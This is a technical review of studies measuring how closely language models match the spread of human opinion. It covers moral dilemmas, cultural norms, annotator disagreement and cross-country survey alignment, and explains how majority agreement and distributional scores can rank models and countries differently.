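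Russo and colleagues summarize the temperature 1 results as about 0.25 for OpenAI's models and 0.28 for Claude, although no Claude model in their table scores below 0.29. The panel, which draws each answer from a different model, did best. When told to answer as a Reddit user of a certain age and gender, the model scored 0.27 or 0.29, depending on how the team chose the persona, so differences in who comments probably don't explain the gap.

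The gap also grew as people disagreed more. It was small when more than 90% of commenters agreed. Where commenters split about evenly, the average gap rose to 0.34 for OpenAI's models and about 0.3 for the panel, because even the best models often gave one verdict almost every time, usually "acceptable". If people split 50/50, a gap of 0.34 means the model splits 84/16.

Some of the gap may arise because the commenters read the original posts, while the models read retellings that may have left out details that swayed the commenters. The prompt may also contribute, because it asks about "the main actor", who isn't always easy to identify. In one published example, a 20-year-old supervisor at a restaurant writes up her 16-year-old sister, a new cashier, without the warnings that the rules require. If a model judges the cashier and a commenter judges the supervisor, their verdicts can differ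 even if they would agree about each sister.

### Comparing the gaps with two simple programs

Let $c$ be the share of commenters who gave the majority verdict. A program that always gives that verdict has a gap of $1-c$, and one that always answers 50/50 has a gap of $c-0.5$. The two gaps are equal at $c=0.75$, as in earlier sections.

The dataset has about 324 dilemmas in each of five bands of consensus. If the dilemmas are spread evenly within each band, the two programs score as follows.

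| Share giving the majority verdict | Always the majority verdict | Always 50/50 |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 60–70% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 70–80% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80–90% | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 90–100% | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| All dilemmas | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Both programs average 0.25, about the same as OpenAI's models. The other seven models all did worse than either program, and the panel's lead is only 0.03.

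In the most divided band, the 50/50 program has a gap of 0.05, much smaller than the 0.34 for OpenAI's models and about 0.3 for the panel. Yet it would score zero on majority agreement because it has no top answer, though it would match the majority half the time if a researcher broke its ties at random. The result reverses on near-unanimous dilemmas, where the 50/50 program has a gap of about 0.45 and the models are close to people.

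Russo and colleagues give the figures between these extremes only in a chart. If the gap for OpenAI's models falls in a straight line from 0.34 at an even split and averages 0.25, it would equal both programs' gaps at $c=0.75$. The 50/50 program would beat the models below that point, and the majority program would beat them above it. A program that could tell divided dilemmas from clear ones, and switched between the two strategies at that point, would have an average gap of 0.125. The models' average gap is about twice that, so they make little use of whatever they know about which dilemmas divide people.

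The temperature 0 column gives a rough view of majority agreement, which the team didn't compute. If a model always repeats one verdict, its gap is

$$\Delta_i=(1-c_i)+(2c_i-1)\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{the model's verdict is the minority one}] .$$

Because the first term is the same for every model, ranking models by their gap at temperature 0 is the same as ranking them by how often they side with the minority, with mistakes on clear cases counting for more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the largest gap of the ten models, at 0.41. If mistakes were equally common at every level of consensus, it would have sided with the minority on about 32% of dilemmas, compared with 18% for GPT-4o mini. The true figures are probably higher, since mistakes on divided dilemmas are easier to make and add less to the gap.

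At temperature 1, Sonnet ties for fourth, overtaking Qwen 1.5, Llama 3 and Mistral Large, which all made fewer or less serious mistakes than Sonnet at temperature 0. This is close to a documented ranking reversal, but the majority score here is weighted, and hosted models don't always give identical outputs at temperature 0.

### The reasons models give

Russo and colleagues also compared the values in the written reasons. A classifier extracted 3,783 distinct value expressions, such as "emotional well-being of your brother". The team clustered them automatically, and five people refined the clusters into 60 values.

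Nine of the ten values that people mention most often are also among the models' ten most common. But the top ten account for 81.6% of the models' mentions, compared with 35.2% of people's. Autonomy makes up 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's, while values such as inclusivity and child welfare appear more often in people's reasons. The values in the reasons for a dilemma had an average normalized entropy of 0.57 for people and 0.46 for models, and the difference was largest on divided dilemmas.

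This is the same concentration as in the verdicts, but the previous section's caution about comparing one model with many people also applies here, because 32 commenters each have their own vocabulary.

The team's remedy, Dynamic Moral Profiling, varies the prompt using human values. They first count how often each of the 60 values appears in the human reasons, then estimate a distribution of values for each topic, keeping it fairly close to the overall one. For each judgment, they draw a few values from the topic's distribution, give each a weight, and tell the model to judge by that profile. One prompt might emphasize honesty and family, and the next privacy.

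The average gap fell from 0.22 for the panel to 0.08, and the share of mentions going to the models' top ten values fell from 81.6% to 51.3%. Profiles built from moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into six types such as care and loyalty, did not improve the results.

The gain is impressive, but some of the evidence is odd. On the most divided dilemmas, the gap fell from 0.31 to 0.05. A program that always states 50% would also score 0.05. If commenters split evenly, even a model that matched their distribution exactly would miss by 0.07 on average over 32 independent answers, because of sampling noise. The paper doesn't explain how the method got below that.

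The overall gap of 0.08 is harder to attribute to answering evenly, since even the program that switches strategies at 75% doesn't match it. However, the team counted the values in all the human reasons in the dataset, including those for the test dilemmas. The profiles describe topics, so they don't show how people split on any one dilemma, but a test on a different forum would be more convincing.

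Someone who asks a chatbot for advice usually gets one reply, so varied replies across many calls don't help them much. Russo and colleagues suggest a single reply could set out several moral views instead.

### Local custom or personal preference

In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) studied a narrower kind of everyday judgment, in which a custom conflicts with someone's preference. For example, a guest at a family dinner in Ukraine would prefer to leave some food, but it is polite there to finish the meal and compliment the host. The only choices are to follow the custom or allow the preference.

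The human data come from 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, who gave 4,098 judgments on 63 scenarios. For each scenario they said what they would do and what most people would consider appropriate. About 80% chose the more common answer when the scenario took place in their own country, compared with about 90% when it took place elsewhere. These percentages are probably somewhat high, because the groups they are based on seem to be small, and a small group can look united by chance. Many published examples have shares such as 20%, 66.7% and 83.3%, which suggest groups of five or six people.

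Six tuned models answered the same two questions. The next table shows how often each model allowed the personal preference when the prompt gave it no persona, and its error relative to the rate among people.

| Model | Own choice: allows preference | Error | What is appropriate: allows preference | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.4% | 0.030 | 9.7% | 0.152 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 38.6% | 0.112 | 17.6% | 0.073 |
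| GPT-5.4 mini | 13.6% | 0.138 | 9.7% | 0.152 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.6% | 0.152 | 8.5% | 0.164 |
| Qwen3 4B | 11.4% | 0.161 | 3.4% | 0.215 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 64.8% | 0.373 | 43.2% | 0.183 |

GPT-5.4 mini matched the majority choice most often on both questions. But Llama had a much smaller distributional error on people's own choices, and DeepSeek had a much smaller one on what is appropriate. The two scores therefore rank the models differently on the same scenarios and human answers.

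The error is a weak distributional score, though. All twelve errors in the table equal, to within rounding, the difference between the model's overall rate and a single human rate, about 27.4% for own choices and 24.9% for what is appropriate. The score therefore does not depend on which scenarios a model gets right. A program that allowed the preference at random a quarter of the time, whatever the scenario, would have an error close to zero. If the error were measured scenario by scenario, no model that gives one answer per scenario could reach Llama's 0.030, because people disagreed too much.

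A program that always followed the custom would probably match the majority in most scenarios, but it would have an error of 0.249 on the question of what is appropriate. Qwen comes close to this, following the custom 96.6% of the time. Borah and colleagues warn that models inclined to follow norms can match the most common answer without weighing the custom against the preference.

They also tested whether the models were less decisive on the scenarios that divided people. The highest correlation between human and model agreement was only 0.24, for GPT-5.4 mini, so variation in the model's agreement accounts for about 6% of the variation in people's agreement. The models ran at temperature 0, so any variation in their answers had to come from changing the persona in the prompt.

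The models also disagreed with the majority in some ordinary situations. In one scenario, a friend at a Brazilian market waves someone to the front of a queue. At least 83% of people preferred to wait their turn, but the models chose this at most 20% of the time on average. In another, set on an Argentine bus, 73% of people would stay seated for comfort instead of offering their seat, but no model chose this.

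Borah and colleagues also compared base and tuned versions of four model families on their full benchmark of 318,720 variations, which also varies the two people's age, gender and country. Tuning made Llama much more willing to allow the preference and Qwen slightly more so, but it made DeepSeek and especially Mistral more likely to follow the custom. One possible reason is that developers tune for different things. Meta describes tuning Llama for helpfulness and safety using human feedback, while Mistral's documentation describes little beyond instruction training. Borah and colleagues present this as context, since the developers don't publish their full training data.

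This comparison measures how often a model allows the preference, and only the tuned versions answered the human survey, so it doesn't show whether tuning brought the models closer to people. A shift toward custom improves the match with people if a model allowed preferences too often, and worsens it if the model already followed custom too much.

The models' leanings also depend on the wording. Tuned Mistral allowed the preference in less than 1% of benchmark decisions but in 42.6% of the survey's questions about its own choice, though the survey covered far fewer scenarios. The order of the options mattered too. OLMo-2 chose the custom for itself 42% of the time when the custom was listed first and 88% of the time when it was listed second.

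### Does predicting the majority help to predict disagreement?

Judging whether a post is hateful also depends on norms, and people who label such posts for a living often disagree. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, scored the same models on how well they predicted the majority label and how people's labels were split. The three tasks were detecting hate speech, identifying emotions in posts, and choosing the better of two chatbot replies. At least four people had labeled each item. The majority score is F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms. The score for the split is the gap between the model's share of positive labels and people's share.

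Models that were better at predicting the majority view were only sometimes better at predicting disagreement. In one of the emotion tasks, the model had to state what percentage of people would label a post as emotionally ambiguous. The table shows the results for 1,000 posts. The prompt included no examples, and the model answered without reasoning first.

| Model | Majority label (F1) | Distance from people's split |
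|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.280 |
| Tulu 3.1 8B | 0.499 | 0.309 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.487 | 0.258 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.392 | 0.265 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.273 | 0.256 |

DeepSeek-V3 has the best F1 and the second-worst distance, while Qwen2.5 32B has the worst F1 and the best distance. This is a ranking reversal between tuned models, though with F1 in place of plain agreement. The reversal doesn't appear on chatbot replies, where DeepSeek-V3 leads on both scores.

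Larger models improved on smaller ones more reliably at predicting the majority label than at matching how people's judgments split. Across 30 combinations of dataset, prompt and type of reasoning, larger models predicted the majority label better in 87% and came closer to the split in 70%. On posts where between a third and a half of people held the minority view, they came closer to the split in only 57%.

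On those most divided items, a program that always answered 50% would be off by at most 0.167, and by 0.1 or less when four or five people had labeled the item. The closest large language model was off by 0.156, and most were off by more than 0.2. The 50/50 program therefore almost certainly beats all of them here, as it does on the most divided Reddit dilemmas. Small models that the team trained on people's splits did better than the large ones on most datasets.

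The type of training also affected the two scores differently. Ni and colleagues compared preference-tuned models with reasoning models trained on tasks with checkable answers. On the most divided items, the reasoning models came closer to people's split in only 18% of comparisons. When the team instead repeatedly sampled guesses at the most likely human label, the reasoning models had the better majority score in 62.5% of comparisons. In a sample of cases where DeepSeek's two kinds of model diverged, the reasoning model usually answered as if everyone would apply the labeling guidelines the same way, while the preference-tuned model took people's differing backgrounds into account. Asking preference-tuned models to reason briefly before answering improved both scores, so reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the problem.

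The clearest reversal comes from an older study outside moral judgment. *Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?* (Lee, An and Thorne, 2023) tested models on sentence-pair judgments collected by Nie and colleagues. On one set of 1,599 pairs, text-davinci-003 matched the majority label 63.3% of the time and Stable Vicuna, a small tuned chatbot, 45.4%. But Stable Vicuna had the smaller Jensen–Shannon distance from the human answers, 0.303 against 0.373. The comparison used the same items and human answers for both models, and read both models' answers from token probabilities.

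Lee and colleagues saw a similar result on the 100 most divided items and called it a coincidence, because Stable Vicuna was unsure about almost everything. The distances support this explanation. Stable Vicuna's distance of 0.303 on the 1,599 pairs is almost the same as the 0.302 that Nie and colleagues found for an even guess.

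## Which country's opinions does a model resemble?

Studies usually find that a model's answers are closest to those of people in the United States and other rich, mostly Western countries. But the order of countries depends on the score and on how researchers read out the model's answers. Some countries rank high mainly because their people are divided. In one experiment, the country that came last on one score came first on another.

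### One model and 2,556 questions

Durmus and colleagues asked one Anthropic model all 2,556 questions in GlobalOpinionQA. Anthropic had tuned the model with feedback mostly from North Americans and with Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a short list of written principles. Some of the principles encouraged it to consider views from outside the US. For each country, the team measured the Jensen–Shannon similarity between the model's answers and people's answers to each question, then averaged the results.

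The model's answers were closest to those of people in the US, Canada, Australia, and some European and South American countries. Durmus and colleagues think this is probably because the training text and human feedback were mostly in English, but they didn't test that explanation.

One question asks whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans, 48.67% of Turks and 83.08% of Russians chose it. If everyone else chose democracy, the model's top answer matches the majority in the US and Turkey but not in Russia. Majority agreement would therefore give the US and Turkey the same score. The similarity scores would be 0.55 for the US, 0.49 for Turkey and 0.22 for Russia. Even the American score is low, because the model puts nearly all its probability on one answer while Americans are divided.

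The team then asked the model how someone from each of six countries would respond. On average, its answers became most similar to those of the country in the prompt, but on some questions they turned into stereotypes. By default, when asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, the model answered "depends on the situation" 67.3% of the time. Answering as a Russian, it called such sex unacceptable 73.9% of the time and acceptable 0.5% of the time. Among Russians, 42.1% call it acceptable, the most common answer, and about 31% call it unacceptable. The model's most common answer therefore did not match the Russians', and its total variation distance from their answers was at least 0.43.

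Durmus and colleagues found that translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not bring the model's answers closer to those of people who speak those languages. Questions in Russian still produced answers closest to those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans. By contrast, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, found that with newer models, using a country's own language improved the match in more than 82% of 240 comparisons. For China, the average similarity rose from 0.812 with English prompts to 0.837 with Chinese ones. Several differences between the studies could explain the conflicting results. Durmus and colleagues had the model translate the questions, with native speakers checking the results, and read token probabilities. Liu and colleagues used the survey's official translations and asked the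 models to state percentages.

### Two countries and ten questions

Majority agreement and a distributional score can rank two countries in opposite orders for the same model. Suppose a model answers ten questions, each with options A and B, and gives A a 99% probability on all of them. In Country X, 51% of people choose A on every question. In Country Y, 90% choose A on eight questions and 40% on the other two.

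| | Country X | Country Y |
|---|---|---|
| Questions where the model's top answer is the majority answer | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Average distance, model gives A 99% | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| Average distance, model gives A 55% | 0.04 | 0.31 |

Distance here means total variation distance. The 99% model resembles Country X more by majority agreement but Country Y more by distance, because X's majorities are narrow and most of Y's are large.

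The last row shows a second model with the same top answers but much less confidence, and this model is closer to X by distance as well. The order by distance changes when the model gives A about 72%. Preference tuning could therefore change which country a model seems to resemble by concentrating its answers, even if its top answers stayed the same.

No published study appears to rank countries by both majority agreement and a distributional score for the same model, so this kind of reversal remains hypothetical for countries. Liu and colleagues come closest in *Speak vs. Know*, but they report the top-answer score only as an average over all 66 countries and regions. Researchers have documented that country rankings change when the readout, the baseline or the type of distance changes.

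### Why Mongolia came second

In a 2025 study, Liu and colleagues had eight models state percentages for 144 World Values Survey questions. GPT-5 had the highest average similarity to the 66 countries and regions (0.862 on OpinionQA's Wasserstein scale). DeepSeek-R1 was most similar to the US (0.897) and Chile (0.895), and least similar to Egypt and Myanmar (about 0.79). It was not especially similar to China, although DeepSeek is a Chinese company.

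Slovakia and Mongolia scored surprisingly high. The researchers first suggested that the model might have picked up indirect signals about these countries, for example from regional media. A year later, they gave a simpler explanation for Mongolia: its people's answers are close to an even split, and evenly divided groups tend to look closest to any model that spreads its percentages widely. Mongolia ranked second of the 66 for OLMo 3.1 32B, just behind the US, even though that model's training data contain almost no Mongolian text.

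The table compares three models with a program that always answers evenly. The models received no instruction to answer for any country.

| | United States | Mongolia | Myanmar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 0.800 | 0.863 | 0.750 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.905 | 0.879 | 0.783 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.906 | 0.875 | 0.772 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.892 | 0.888 | 0.767 |

The models close between 46% and 53% of the distance from an even split to a perfect match for the US, but only 9% to 18% for Mongolia and 7% to 13% for Myanmar. On this measure, Mongolia is much more like Myanmar than the US. Myanmar has the lowest raw scores of the three. Mongolia's raw scores are closer to those of the US because an even split already scores 0.863 for Mongolia, and the models improve on that very little.

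Liu and colleagues then ranked the countries again using their balanced distribution, which blends the stated percentages with token probabilities. On average across six models, Mongolia fell 11.3 places, Mexico 9.0 and Thailand 7.3, while the Netherlands rose 15.2 places, Germany 12.2 and New Zealand 9.7. Mongolia had the largest fall, from 15th to 39th under Llama 3.1, and it fell from second to tenth under OLMo.

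These moves look dramatic partly because countries in the middle of the list have very similar scores. With GPT-4.1, for instance, the countries ranked 15th to 19th all score 0.881 or 0.880, so a tiny change in score can move a country several places. Mongolia's average score fell by only 0.034. The overall order stayed mostly the same, with rank correlations between the old and new lists of 0.88 to 0.99. The US and Northern Ireland stayed near the top for every model, although Canada overtook the US under Llama and OLMo. Myanmar, Egypt, Libya and Iraq stayed near the bottom.

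To check whether the new order was better, the team measured how well the models answered questions about everyday culture, such as food and festivals, in 11 of the countries. In 10 of 12 comparisons, the balanced scores tracked this knowledge more closely than the stated percentages did. This gives the correction some support, but plain token probabilities tracked it most closely in four of the 12, and 11 countries is a small sample. It's also unclear how closely cultural knowledge and similarity of opinion should be related, since a model can answer questions about a country's festivals correctly without matching its people's opinions.

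On a single question, the closest country can be quite different from those that usually rank closest. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, compared a model's answer distribution with those of several countries on whether people would object to having homosexual neighbors. By Kullback–Leibler divergence, the model was closest to Russia and Vietnam and furthest from the Netherlands. This alone is weak evidence that the model shared Russian or Vietnamese views, since it may simply have split its answers almost evenly.

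### Rankings from average answers

Many cross-country studies compare only averages. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models by telling them to answer as an average person from each of 20 countries. The models took the Values Survey Module, a 24-question survey by the psychologist Geert Hofstede that gives scores on six cultural dimensions, such as individualism. The study compared each model's six scores for a country with the country's published ones.

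By the plain difference between the scores, the models matched India best. Sukiennik and colleagues rejected this result because the models gave every country similar, middling scores, and India's real scores happen to be close to the world average. They proposed a deviation ratio instead:

$$\text{deviation ratio}=\frac{\text{country's average distance from the world average}}{\text{model's average distance from the country}} .$$

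Suppose one country is 5 points from the world average and the model misses it by 5, while another is 30 points from the average and the model misses it by 15. The model is closer to the first country by plain difference, but dividing each country's distance from the average by the model's miss gives a ratio of 1 for the first country and 2 for the second. The US had by far the highest ratio, at 1.99, followed by Germany (1.13) and Japan (1.03). India dropped to fourth, at 1.02, and Bangladesh came last, at 0.59.

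A program that gave the world average for every country would have a ratio of exactly 1 each time, because the two distances would be the same. Only five of the 20 countries score above 1, and only the US and Germany by more than 0.03. For the other 15, including China (0.87), the models did worse on average than this program would have. The new measure makes the US look exceptional and also suggests that the models had little success imitating most other countries.

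The ranking of models also changed between the two measures. GLM-4, a small model with 9 billion parameters, and the two models behind it kept their places, but the next six came in a different order. Both measures use average scores, so neither shows whether a model reproduced the disagreement within a country.

Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, had four small tuned models answer 143 World Values Survey questions in English, German and Czech, then compared two scores on the same answers. The first was the squared difference between the model's average answer and a country's, after rescaling all answers to run from 0 to 1. The second was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's and the country's answer distributions.

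The two scores can diverge because very different distributions can have the same average. If half a country answers 1 on a ten-point scale and half answers 10, the average is 5.5. A model that always answers 5 or 6 will match this average to within half a point, even though nobody in the country gives those answers.

The correlation between the two scores was 0.832 for Mistral, 0.691 for EuroLLM and 0.617 for Qwen2.5, but only 0.276 for LLaMA 3. These figures pool different prompts, languages and countries, so they don't measure agreement about countries alone. However, the individual results show a change of order. The table gives Qwen2.5's results when it answered many times in English with only a number. Lower means closer on both scores.

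| Country | Squared difference between averages | Kullback–Leibler divergence |
|---|---|---|
| China | 0.065 | 1.33 |
| United States | 0.074 | 1.27 |
| United Kingdom | 0.075 | 1.17 |
| Iran | 0.076 | 1.35 |
| Czechia | 0.080 | 1.48 |
| Germany | 0.081 | 1.15 |

Qwen's average answers are closest to China's and furthest from Germany's, but its distribution of answers is closest to Germany's, with China fourth. The differences between the averages are small, though, and when Qwen explained its reasoning before giving a number, both scores ranked the six countries in the same order, from the United Kingdom (closest) to Iran (furthest).

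Libovický also checked whether the models' answers correlate the way people's do. In human surveys, for example, people who want religion to have a larger role in society might also tend to hold traditional views about mothers and work. He calculated the correlation between every pair of questions, once across people and once across a model's repeated sessions, and measured the distance between the two sets of correlations. Mistral had the best scores on both averages and distributions when it reasoned first (0.022 and 0.26 for the US). But its answers were correlated much more rigidly than people's. Its correlations were 1.62 away from those of Americans, while the largest distance between any two of the six countries was 0.95.

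This third measure can also reorder countries. When LLaMA 3 answered in English with numbers only, its average answers were as close to the US's as to any other country's, but on the correlation measure it was nearest to China (0.93) and furthest from the US (1.26). This is partly because answers are more strongly correlated in the US than in China, so a model whose answers had no correlations would also be closer to China (1.13) than to the US (1.66).

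### Newer European evidence

The European Social Survey allows similar comparisons among countries that are more alike. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, gave two small tuned models descriptions of real respondents from 30 countries, 685 per country, and had the models answer 42 survey items as those respondents. For each item, Wang correlated the countries' average simulated answers with their average real answers. The median correlation was −0.03 when the descriptions gave only gender, age and birth year. Adding the name of the country raised it to 0.52, and adding more personal details did not consistently improve it.

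Most of the prompts gave only a numerical range, such as "0–10", without saying what the ends meant. On items where a high number unexpectedly means less of something, the models ranked some countries backwards. Describing the ends of the scale in words fixed the problem. A low score for a country can therefore mean that the model misread the scale.

A much simpler method, averaging the real answers from neighboring countries, estimated each country's level more accurately than any version of the models did and ranked the countries about as well. The models had only 7 and 8 billion parameters, so larger ones might close this gap. However well they matched the country averages, the models were close to useless at predicting individual people's answers.

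Correlations also don't measure how far a model's estimates are from the real values. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) reports correlations of 0.63 to 0.70 between Claude's simulated country averages and the real ones across the 27 EU states. A model that placed every country exactly 20 points too high would have a perfect correlation, so the paper warns against treating these correlations as evidence of overall accuracy.

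*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) tested the strongest models in this group of studies. Ten commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, answered questions on values and opinions 20 times each. The team took each model's most frequent answer and measured its distance on the scale from every respondent's answer. On average, the models were closest to people in Sweden and furthest from people in Bulgaria, with a gap of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. They were generally closer to people in Scandinavian and central European countries and further from people in some Balkan and Baltic countries.

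Demographics don't seem to explain the differences between countries. The team reweighted the respondents so that every country had about the same mix of education, income, religion and other traits, and the differences barely shrank.

This score has its own bias. It compares one answer per model with everybody's answers, so a model that answers in the middle of a scale is never very far from anyone. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large tended to do this and had the two highest overall scores, 0.745 and 0.708, compared with 0.581 for GPT-5.5. Countries where people prefer the ends of the scale are also at a disadvantage. Wightman and colleagues checked for this bias and concluded that it doesn't explain their main findings, although it may explain part of the pattern, especially for those two models. The comparison also omits eight questions that at least one model never answered, many of them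 on controversial subjects.

### Does training change which countries a model resembles?

Durmus and colleagues found that the amount of preference training a model had received barely changed which countries' opinions its answers most resembled. This surprised them, because earlier work had found that the amount of such training strongly affects models' expressed personality and politics. But more training could still have moved the model's answers away from every country's opinions at once, leaving the order of the countries unchanged. That would fit the results for matched pairs, in which the tuned versions were further than the base versions from the answers of Americans, Germans and Japanese people.

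In *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) studied 59 countries using token probabilities and a similarity score derived from Jensen–Shannon divergence. The models simulated people from wealthier and more technologically advanced countries more accurately. Preference tuning did not systematically improve average accuracy or make accuracy more equal across countries. Preference data from human annotators generally preserved accuracy better than data from AI annotators. Further training on text in a particular language improved accuracy for countries that speak it, but unevenly.

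Training a model on survey answers raises its scores, but much of the gain doesn't come from learning how countries differ. In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025), researchers trained Vicuna 7B, a small chatbot, on real answer distributions. Its similarity to the World Values Survey results (1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence) rose from 0.749 to 0.808. When the researchers replaced the country in each test prompt with a random other one, the trained model still scored 0.789, so about two-thirds of the improvement remained. The model had probably learned mostly what survey answers look like in general.

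*Aligned but Flattened* (Zhang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) found that this sort of training can also erase differences between countries. The researchers took six small tuned models, trained them further on answers from 20 people in each of 14 countries, and tested how well they predicted the answers of 80 other people per country. The alignment score, which gives partial credit for near misses, rose for every model, by between 1.7 and 11.9 points out of 100.

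The team also measured how much the models' answers differed when they played people from different countries. Real people score 37.9 on this diversity measure. The models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before the extra training, and all scored below 11 afterward. One version of Gemma 2 scored 0.5, so it gave nearly the same answers whichever country was in the prompt. A model like that will look closest to whichever country already holds those views, so its country ranking depends much more on the countries' own opinions than on any ability to imitate them.

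The next table shows how often the models gave the most common human answer, and how many different answers they used per question.

| Model | Most common answer, before | Most common answer, after | Different answers, before | Different answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 40.9% | 47.6% | 2.48 | 1.07 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.6% | 55.6% | 2.66 | 1.06 |
| Qwen3 4B | 38.5% | 52.3% | 2.39 | 1.42 |
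| Mistral 7B | 40.2% | 54.8% | 2.64 | 1.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.6% | 56.5% | 2.31 | 1.65 |
| Llama 3 8B | 40.8% | 57.7% | 2.06 | 1.51 |
| People | 50.0% | – | 3.61 | – |

Five of the six models ended up giving the majority answer more often than people do, while using fewer than half as many different answers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models gained by settling on the majority view, but this is only part of the explanation. After training, Qwen2.5 almost always gave the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly, so its 55.6% is roughly its majority agreement. A model that had learned the majority view on every question would be near 100%.

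On some questions, the models settled on an answer that wasn't the most common one among people. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8% of people chose "trust somewhat", but nearly all of the trained models chose "do not trust very much" every time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this was a safe choice because it is close to most people's answers. But an option chosen by more than half of people earns the most partial credit, so the scoring rule can't explain why the models avoided "trust somewhat".

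Accuracy fell for some groups even as the averages improved. For one Nigerian persona, a Qwen model's alignment score fell from 51.5 to 37.6 after training.

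## Can a closer match in spread come with the wrong top answer?

In several 2026 studies, the system whose answers were spread most like people's was worse than its rivals at picking the most popular answer. Sometimes that system was a program that ignores the question. But when researchers trained a model on real survey answers, its spread and its top answers usually improved together.

Most of this evidence compares simulators, personas and simple baselines, so it is of little use for comparing base models with preference-tuned ones. The few comparisons that include a base model either show one of the scores only in charts or measure accuracy against individual respondents.

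### A bell curve against simulated shoppers

*RADIUS*, a paper from Amazon, tested its survey measures on a simulator that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a tuned model. The team built personas from three kinds of record, which were answers to social science surveys, film critics' reviews, and people's online shopping histories. For each kind, 1,000 personas answered every question once, and the team pooled the answers. The questions came from the General Social Survey and from OpinionQA's polls on family life, politics, and food and medicine.

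Top-rank match is the measure closest to majority agreement, and it allows for ties. The team resamples the human answers to each question 1,000 times to get a confidence interval for each option's share. Any option whose interval overlaps that of the most popular option counts as a joint top answer. The simulator scores 1 if its top answer is in that group and 0 otherwise.

The other ranking measure, rank correlation, compares the whole order. If $d_i$ is the difference between an option's rank among people and its rank in the simulation, and there are $K$ options, then

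$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{K(K^2-1)} ,$$

which the team rescales to $(\rho+1)/2$. A score of 1 means the same order, and 0 means the exact reverse. A simulator that swaps the two most popular of three options still scores 0.75, so a high rank correlation doesn't guarantee the right top answer.

The table shows the results on the General Social Survey. The bell curve is a normal distribution over the options that does not depend on the question's content.

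| Source of the answers | Top-rank match | Rank correlation | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personas from shopping histories | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| Personas from survey answers | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.31 |
| Personas from film reviews | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| Bell curve | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.25 |

The shopping personas pick the top answer far more often than the bell curve does, but the bell curve is closer to the human distribution. Both differences are statistically significant. This is a ranking reversal, though the bell curve isn't a language model.

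The curve has a smaller distance than the personas, but this is not evidence of knowledge of opinion, because an even split across the options has the same distance, 0.25. The personas did worse than both because their answers were concentrated on one or two options, as tuned models' answers tend to be. All three persona sources therefore have negative SimBench scores on this survey.

The reversal appears in only some of the comparisons. On the politics poll, the personas from survey answers beat the curve on both top-rank match (0.65 against 0.36) and distance (0.28 against 0.31), though the second difference isn't significant. The personas from shopping histories and film reviews again won on top-rank match and lost on distance. On the food and medicine poll, the shopping personas led on both scores. On the family poll, the curve was clearly closer to people than any of the personas were,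 and the shopping personas' lead on top-rank match (0.48 against 0.39) could be due to chance.

Two single questions show how far the scores can diverge in each direction.

| Question | People | Simulated answers | Top answer | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Views on sexual relations between two adults of the same sex (shopping personas) | 35/4/6/55 | 0/0/0/100 | right | 0.45 |
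| "Which statement comes closer to your view?", from the family poll (survey personas) | 53/46/1 | 45/54/1 | wrong | 0.08 |

On the question about same-sex relations, 998 of the 1,000 personas gave the answer that 55% of people gave. An even split would have been closer, at 0.40. On the family question, the simulated shares are off by about 8 points, which would be good enough for many uses, but the less popular statement comes out ahead.

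The size of the survey partly determines whether that counts as a mistake. About 4,900 people answered the family question, so the intervals around 53% and 46% are narrow and don't overlap. If only 500 people had answered and split the same way, the intervals would have overlapped and the simulator would have scored 1. The team acknowledges this, and that two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the options is real. Top-rank match is therefore more lenient than plain majority agreement, especially on small surveys.

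### A simulator trained on survey answers

The Amazon team also looked for reversals in a simulator that other researchers had designed. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* describes how to train a model to predict a country's answers to the World Values Survey. A typical prompt asks how interested in politics someone from Andorra would say they are, and gives four options. The training target is the real split among Andorrans, which is 15%, 29%, 28% and 28%.

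The researchers read the model's prediction $M$ from its token probabilities, as in OpinionQA. They trained the model to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}(H\,\|\,M)$ from the country's real distribution $H$. To save computing power, they trained only a small set of added weights and left the original network unchanged. They used 6,841 country-question pairs from 46 countries. For testing, they held back two groups of countries, one of them African, and the questions on politics. They trained seven models with between 7 and 32 billion parameters.

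This training objective has no term for the top answer. Suppose people split 52/48 and the model answers 95/5. If training moves the model to 45/55, the loss falls from 0.77 to 0.01 (using natural logarithms), even though the model's top answer changes from right to wrong.

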